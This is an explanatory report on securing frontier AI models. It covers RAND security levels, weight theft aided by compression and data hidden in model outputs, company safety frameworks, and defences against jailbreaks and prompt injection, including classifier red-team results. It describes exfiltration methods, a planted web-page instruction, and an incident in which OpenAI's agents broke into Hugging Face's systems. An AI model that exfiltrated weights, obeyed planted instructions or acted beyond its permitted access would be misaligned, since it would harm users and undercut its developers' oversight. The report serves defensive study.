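At security level 4 (SL4), RAND treats ordinary software and general-purpose hardware as untrustworthy, because a state may know of dozens of unpublished flaws. Critical protections have to be part of the hardware. RAND also expects the developer to isolate the machines that store the weights, ban personal devices near them, vet its investors, and repeatedly test its defenses by trying to smuggle the weights out.

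SL4 also introduces confidential computing. Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and during transfer, but a computer normally has to decrypt data in its memory to work on it, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy it then. With confidential computing, the data stays encrypted in memory and the chip decrypts it only inside a protected area. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the strategic next step for protecting weights. But in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for everyday use, so it asked for it only "when available".

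SL5 requires a completely isolated network for all weights except those serving customers. Nobody enters the secure area unsupervised, and the company protects its executives and other key staff against personal threats. Engineers may not connect an outside device, even to repair a critical service. RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. It also recommended developing new secure hardware that could run a model without releasing its weights.

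Some experts thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most disputed measures were those that would slow research or change a company's culture.

### Limits on outgoing data

SL4 includes a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit relies on the weights being a large file. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes. If the limit holds any leak to 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy them all. The thief might be discovered in that time, and the model would probably be obsolete.

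RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and little burden to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief may not need to take all 2 terabytes. Companies often shrink models to a half or a quarter of their original size to make them cheaper to run, but these versions have to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights further, because a badly degraded copy can be repaired later with more training. The paper claims 16-fold compression with little loss, which would reduce the 2,000 days to 125.

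### What the compression tests found

The researchers replaced groups of weights with references to a shared table of typical patterns, which takes much less space but loses detail. They then rebuilt the approximate weights and trained the model further. They measured how much performance the model lost with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column below applies each result to the example of a model with a trillion weights and a leak of 1 gigabyte a day.

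| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score after repair | Days to leak a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 | 2,000 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 254 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 144 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 73 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 | 2,000 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 376 |
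| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 283 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 190 |

The claim of 16-fold compression is based on the version of Qwen2-1.5B with 1.15 bits per weight. By simple division that is a 14-fold reduction, so the theft would take 144 days instead of 125. Even so, the model lost only 1.6 points, while a leading method designed for everyday use left it no better than guessing when compressed to the same size. The training that repaired the compressed model used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model with random weights still scored at chance after the same repair training, so the ability came from the compressed weights and not from the repair.

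The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. But it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so it is hard to say whether its size or the reduced training caused the drop.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. When they shrank the 70-billion-weight Llama-3-70B as much as 160-fold, the restored weights stayed close to the originals. But they lacked the resources to test fully how well that model still worked, and small errors in the weights can add up to large errors in the answers. The models they did test fully are hundreds of times smaller than the trillion-weight model in the example. The evidence supports a reduction of roughly 14-fold for one small model, but doesn't show what a thief could achieve with a leading one.

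### A model of the theft

To estimate what compression would mean in practice, the researchers imagined an attacker who has already broken into a server that holds unencrypted weights. The defender inspects outgoing traffic for anything unusual. The attacker therefore hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to accounts that he controls. The time this takes, in days, is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

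M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the attacker's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p)^T.

The paper assumes a model with 1.8 trillion weights, compressed 32-fold. At the top of its range, the attacker controls 200,000 accounts, out of perhaps 100 million daily users, and hides data in a tenth of the output. The defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day.

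For a service that sends each user ten pages of text a day, the formula gives a theft time of 6,000 days and about a 0.2% chance of success if the model is not compressed. Compressing the model cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83%. If the service also sends each user one picture a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than four days with it, so adding pictures shortens the theft more than compression does.

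The model also helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed. Ten pages a day for 100 million users comes to about 3 terabytes, more than the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. A cap on a popular service's total output would have to allow that much, so it could not stop a thief by itself. The defender must also limit how much of the traffic a thief can use, for instance by capping each machine separately or finding fake accounts.

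The results depend heavily on guesses, including the defender's chance of noticing the theft. If that chance were 1% each day, stealing the compressed weights from the text service would succeed only 15% of the time. The model also assumes that sending more data does not make the thief easier to notice, and it leaves out the computing work needed to compress the weights on the victim's own machines, which might give the thief away. The 32-fold compression is also slightly greater than that of the most compressed version of Qwen2-1.5B, which had already lost eight points.

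### Defences against a compressed theft

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights themselves. The first was to make them harder to compress. Compression works by finding patterns, so the researchers gave a small model extra training that penalised similarities between rows of weights. This made compression only 3–10% harder. If that means a file 3–10% larger, it would add 4 to 13 days to a 125-day theft.

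The second defence alters the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times should not fit together. But the researchers found that an attacker can use standard mathematics to undo much of the alteration. They recovered one layer of a model with little effort, though recovering all the layers at once was much harder. They concluded that the defence is not enough by itself.

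The researchers had more success with a forensic watermark, a record hidden in a copy's weights of when and where the company made that copy. If a stolen model turns up, the company can identify it and trace the server it came from. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after further training. They call it the most promising of the three, but it helps only after a theft. They did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it, and they report no test of whether it survives the extreme compression they expect a thief to use.

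The paper also discusses changes to the surrounding system, which it did not test. A company can keep the language model on separate machines from the programs that produce pictures and sound, so that only text needs to leave the machines with the weights. In the example above, that would raise the time needed for the theft from under four days back to 188. The company can also compress the model's answers to lower the limit further. Because these servers do one predictable job, unusual behaviour may be easier to notice than on an office network, although demand for AI services varies enough to hide some of it.

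### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

A limit on outgoing data does much less to protect the techniques behind a model, because an employee can explain a good idea in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for RAND, adapts the scale to these techniques. It keeps the five classes of attacker but expands the list of attacks to 44, adding methods such as drawing secrets out of employees in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

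Stolen techniques are less immediately useful than stolen weights because the thief still needs data, computing power and skilled engineers to build a model. But the techniques can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

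The main way to protect techniques is to divide knowledge so that few people know the whole of an important method. This hinders research more than restricting access to a weights file does, because researchers make progress partly by talking to one another. The 2026 study therefore rates the protection of weights and techniques separately. A company might aim for level 4 for its weights, which it can keep in a few guarded places, and accept level 2 for the techniques its staff discuss every day.

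## 2023 to 2026: companies tie security to what their models can do

RAND's scale describes how well a company protects a model, but not how much protection the model needs. Most leading developers now set that level in a safety framework, a published policy that requires specific security measures once a model reaches a specified capability. For example, a model that can only repeat a chemistry textbook might need ordinary business security, while one that could guide a novice through making a chemical weapon should have security strong enough to keep it from criminals.

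METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. All except the one from Naver, a South Korean company, included measures to secure model weights.

A framework usually describes each dangerous capability in a sentence or two, and this description is called a threshold. The company tests its models against the thresholds, typically during training, before release and after release. If a model reaches a threshold, the company strengthens its security against theft of the model and its safeguards against misuse by customers. Most frameworks also state when the company would stop developing or deploying a model it cannot yet protect.

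### How one test result led to stronger security

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied the rule to Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, covers any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

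Nobody can safely test that ability directly, so Anthropic used substitute tasks, including some on how to acquire a virus, and had experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had improved on such tasks but stayed well below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better, and some of the outside testers reported that it differed in kind from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

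Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required it to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It could no longer do this for Opus 4 and CBRN-3, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed that threshold. It therefore applied the next set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it announced on 22 May 2025, according to Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. One new requirement was that a second person approve any employee's access to the weights. Anthropic also added classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers, and kept the option of returning to the lower level if further tests cleared the model.

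### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". ASL-2, the level below, is meant to stop only opportunistic theft.

ASL-3 covers threats from politically motivated hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state-backed campaigns that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excludes states that target it specifically and about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. It also excludes sophisticated insiders and any employee working for a state, willingly or under pressure.

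The exclusion of insiders was new. Until 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explains the change in the changelog to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The harm that CBRN-3 describes comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which the company thinks is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also thinks insiders add little to the risk, because few employees could steal the weights.

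This reasoning depends on what a thief does with the weights, since a single employee who published them would give everyone the unguarded model. The company may still be right that a jailbreak is more likely, but the exclusion makes ASL-3 narrower than SL3 in this respect, because RAND designed SL3 to stop a company's own staff.

### The controls behind ASL-3

Anthropic describes more than 100 new controls, most of them common at companies that take security seriously. An employee who needs access to the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access expires automatically.

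Anthropic's staff computers run only approved programs. Changes to sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature that shows who made each change. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Cloud companies that run Anthropic's models must have equivalent controls.

Anthropic's least conventional control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, similar to the limit in RAND's SL4. Security systems can also block traffic that looks unusual. In May 2025 these limits were "preliminary", and Anthropic expected them to become tight enough to make theft very difficult only over time. Its account doesn't give a figure for the limit, so an outsider cannot work out how long a theft would take, with or without the compression that Brown and colleagues tested. Anthropic did report an immediate benefit from having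 to find out how data was leaving its systems.

Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security. The actual figure was 5.2%, including people in related roles. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design and suggested important improvements. The company was also still reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls, which is important for a rule like two-person approval because attackers will look for cases where it does not apply.

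### What version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two sets of security provisions differ most for the most capable models.

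| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Help expert teams to make new types of such weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use | Security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 |
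| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats | Security roughly equal to SL4, and protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic changed its promises about future models without lowering any protection it already had. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level.

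Anthropic replaced it with a narrower commitment. If the company has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research to the degree its policy describes, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In other situations, Anthropic may pause but has not promised to.

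The company also publishes a roadmap of security goals, which it describes as public goals "against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments. One goal was to launch research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched these projects, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

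The second row of the table shows the split in practice. A model that could help a well-funded team create a new pathogen would be worth stealing for a state weapons programme. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such a model at about SL4, which RAND designed to stop leading state-backed groups. For its own model, it promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3, which does not cover states that target the company. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that anything less than the recommendations is not enough by Anthropic's own account, because they describe what would keep the world safe if everyone followed them.

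Anthropic has since reworded two of these thresholds. In version 3.0, the threshold for new weapons covered models that could significantly help expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, a model must be able to replace the scarce, world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit, which is a harder test. However, the threshold now also includes weapons only about as destructive as COVID-19. In July, Anthropic specified that a model does not meet the threshold for automated research if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic wants this threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define.

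### How five companies' frameworks compare

The table shows version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, dated 8 July 2026, alongside four other frameworks in the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Framework | Capabilities that trigger protections | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Depend on competitors | Depend on competitors |
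| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control | Yes | None listed |

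The companies do not all set thresholds for the same capabilities. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the capability that led OpenAI to slow work on its newest model in August 2026. Google DeepMind is the only one of the five companies with a threshold for manipulation.

The companies also apply protections at different points. OpenAI has two levels for each capability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have appropriate security controls while developing it and safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Meta stops developing a model if it reaches the critical threshold and cannot be made safer. xAI relies more than the others on numerical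 test scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgement about whether a model "significantly" helps someone, provided the test measures the right thing.

Companies also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a biological or chemical weapon beyond the tools available in 2021. For its first weapons threshold, Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. These baselines stay fixed as other companies release stronger models. Meta instead asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Under that wording, a dangerous ability might stop counting once a competitor's model offered it too, and the security requirements tied to it could lapse.

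Anthropic's list of attackers for ASL-3 is more specific than the frameworks' general promise of stronger protection for more dangerous models. It includes the groups that the company does not expect to stop, so a government worried about foreign intelligence services can see that the standard was not designed to stop those services.

### OpenAI's security conditions for GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cyber security if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

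OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one expert-led test, Astra linked several flaws so that when a hardened browser opened a web file, Astra could run commands on the underlying computer. In another, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. It also scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of that material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code from web pages in Chrome. During the new test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

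OpenAI imposed its first conditions before it had finished testing. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. It required isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and more monitoring. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet these requirements. Anthropic had likewise acted on Opus 4 while it was still uncertain.

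OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on 18 August. By then the company was also responding to an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It now required any program that ran code written by a model to do so in a stronger sandbox, a sealed-off environment. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one program would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

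It also required automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

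Many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August because OpenAI had not yet moved them to the new environments. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest training run. It formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

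Most of OpenAI's conditions were meant to keep the model from reaching other people's computers, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 controls were meant to protect the model from theft. Some measures serve both purposes, such as a sealed network, which hinders both the theft of weights and a model's access to the internet. However, the August announcement covers theft only briefly and does not name the attackers that the stronger protection for weights should stop.

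Astra also shows a weakness in waiting for test results. OpenAI had to build at least an early version of the model before it could measure what the model could do, and until August that version was protected by controls meant for less capable models. A company can reduce this gap by preparing early, as Anthropic said it had done after seeing the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Should companies set their own thresholds?

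Companies can change their own rules quickly. OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical, and few legislatures could have responded within a week. Thresholds also let companies focus spending where the danger is. If OpenAI had to monitor every small model as closely as Astra, it would use a fifth more computing power on systems that could do little harm. Anthropic made a similar argument in October 2024, when it removed protection against distillation from ASL-2 because models at that level had not reached a dangerous threshold.

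The main objection is that a company can rewrite its own rules, and may do so just as they become burdensome. Anthropic narrowed its insider requirement eight days before announcing that it had met the standard. Nine months later it dropped its commitment to pause because it feared that competitors with weaker protections would move ahead while it waited, though it said this situation had not yet arisen.

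The company also judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and those judgements are becoming harder. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but acknowledged that this judgement depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company under pressure to release a model has an interest in the outcome of such a close judgement, and it controls the staff who make it. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed its models for catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that the research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety.

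Anthropic defends the 2026 revision as a response to a collective problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic publishes every change to its rules with a record of what is different, and its board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

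The collective argument is a serious reason not to promise an unconditional pause. It is a less convincing reason for a company to promise weaker security than it recommends to others, because a developer can improve its security without stopping work, at least until isolation slows research. Any developer can also make the same argument about its rivals, so if all of them accept it, none has to act first. Outsiders can see from the published record of changes when a company has weakened a promise, but they cannot prevent it.

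Both companies accept that self-imposed rules are not enough. After the August pause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for the whole industry to coordinate on "shared safety standards". Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

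## 2022 to 2026: safeguards against malicious prompts and planted instructions

Someone who wants dangerous help from a model can write a prompt that gets past its safeguards, which may be easier than stealing its weights. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025 partly because it thought such prompts were more likely than theft. An outsider can also plant instructions in a web page or email for someone else's AI system to read. Both attacks exploit the way language models process text.

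### No firm boundary between instructions and data

An AI assistant's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the assistant has fetched into one long sequence of tokens, and the language model predicts what should come next. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to treat each part differently. This training gives the model a tendency to respect the markers, but nothing in the program forces it to.

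Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a bread recipe. The assistant can browse the web, fill in forms and send email. The bakery that runs the page has added a line telling any AI system that reads it to sign its user up for the bakery's newsletter. A person would see that the line has nothing to do with the user's request, but the model receives both as text that looks like instructions, and it may follow both.

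Websites had a similar problem with SQL, the language they use to send commands to their databases. For years, attackers could type SQL into an ordinary web form and have the database run it. The solution was to write the command in advance with gaps for the user's input, so that the database treats whatever fills them as data, even if it looks like a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, that language models have no equivalent, because a database processes commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token.

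### Who is attacking whom

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and often wants information that could harm the public. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. For example, a malicious web page might contain instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files or send private messages to a stranger.

Some defences therefore work against only one of the two. Asking the user to confirm an action can stop the newsletter sign-up, which the user never wanted, but it won't stop a jailbreaker, who will say yes. Closing an account can stop a persistent jailbreaker but not the bakery, which has no account. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to prevent the sign-up, which is safe but not something the user asked for.

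### The main defences

Developers usually combine several defences, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which describes the practices of the Forum's members.

Developers start by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. They show it examples of such requests paired with refusals, then reward it for answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. This changes how the model responds but doesn't remove what it knows, so a user who rewords a request may still get an answer. Training the model to be more cautious may make it decline legitimate medical questions.

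Classifiers check prompts, answers or both separately from the main model, and can block a response before the user sees it. Some are general-purpose language models instructed to look for harmful content, and others are models the developer has trained only for this task. For doubtful cases, a company can use human reviewers, as Microsoft does for some content on its Azure OpenAI service. People may judge these cases better, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations.

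Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's rules come first and the user's requests second, while the model should read text from a web page without obeying it. A model that had learned this perfectly would summarise the recipe and ignore the line about the newsletter. Software can help by marking which text came from outside. David C cites Microsoft work in which such markings made injection harder, though he regards all these methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one.

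Restricting an agent's tools and data limits the damage if the model follows a planted instruction. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending email or running code.) The developer can run the agent in a sandbox and give it access only to the files and websites it needs. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so the wording of a web page cannot change them. If the assistant has no access to forms or email while it reads the recipe, it cannot sign anyone up for anything.

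When an agent needs a powerful tool, the software can require human approval before the agent uses it. The Frontier Model Forum gives running code and opening sensitive data as examples. In the bakery's case, the user would see a request to submit a newsletter form and could decline. This safeguard works only if people read the requests they approve, and someone who gets fifty a day may stop reading them.

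The remaining defences apply to accounts. A developer can verify users' identities, give trusted researchers access to a less restricted model, and watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers. It can respond by blocking an answer, ending a session or, in severe cases, contacting the police. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because an attacker will probably need several tries, and the failed ones may give early warning. However, such logs can intrude on users' privacy.

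### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help someone buy or purify restricted chemicals.

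The researchers then used a model without safety training to write questions and answers for every category on the list. They varied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by rewriting some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks. They added harmless questions from contractors to train the classifiers not to flag ordinary questions.

They trained two classifiers on this material, one to check prompts and one to check answers. After each token the model produces, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the software cuts the answer off. Users can therefore start reading before the whole answer has been checked.

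Anthropic can bar a new topic by changing the list and generating fresh training examples. Classifiers trained on more examples did better in the tests.

### Tests of the first version

For the main test, Sharma and colleagues gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. They focused on universal jailbreaks because someone without scientific training would need help with many steps to make a weapon. If such a person had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting all ten answers would be about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would raise that chance to nearly 100%.

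About 183 people took an active part and, by the researchers' estimate, spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. They submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, even counting answers with half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One seemed to succeed at first, but only because an error in the software around the classifier let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

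The prototype was also far too strict, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The test showed that classifiers could resist determined attackers, but not that they could do so in a usable product.

The researchers next built a more permissive version for chemical weapons and tested it automatically. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to less than 5%. The researchers had discarded any attempt that failed against a model without safety training, so the 86% does not show that most jailbreaks work on an ordinary model.

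In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Across 100 million requests, the same increase would mean 380,000 more refusals. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports that 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. No one got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

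The demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. It told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal service it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. But a real attacker can keep trying for much longer than a week.

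### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier system missed attacks in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone. They replaced its two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found fewer than half as many serious flaws per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old pair.

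To reduce the compute needed, the researchers split the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first classifier can be overcautious because flagging a conversation leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses calculations the model has already made. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm:

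p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a represents the activations at a given token, training sets w and b, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that, for one open-weight model, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so that a small separate classifier would need.

A probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but each of its training examples has only one label for the whole conversation. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and a simple training method would teach the probe to flag those too. The researchers therefore gave more weight in training to the points where the probe's score for harm was highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

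When the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's 55% of the weight. The combination did better than either classifier alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems. A serious flaw here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

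| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Refusals per 100 million real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 73,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 38,000 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 36,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 50,000 |

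The clearest improvement is the reduction in extra compute. Anthropic says the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 0.073% for their own version of the earlier design, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The final system also refuses more requests than either of the intermediate ones. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026.

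The evidence that the final system is harder to break than the two-stage one is weak, because testers found so few flaws in either. If both were equally secure, and every attempt had the same chance of success, testers would still have about an even chance of finding at most one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. They spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one serious flaw took 30 hours to find.

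No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Participants had not found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the reward programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reward programme that finds no universal jailbreak therefore does not show that none exists. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the classifiers, but the paper does not say which findings were theirs.

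Even a successful jailbreak may make a model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of advanced science questions, but scored 32.3% and 49% under two of the jailbreaks. The difference between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that an attacker could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed collection of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests show little, because a real attacker studies the defence and changes tactics. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapt. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences.

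The team used automated methods that propose an attack, measure how well it worked and use the result to improve the next attempt. It also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. The table gives results for the automated attacks.

| Type of defence | Defence | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added wording or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% succeeded |
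| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% succeeded |
| | RPO | 96–98% succeeded |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% succeeded |
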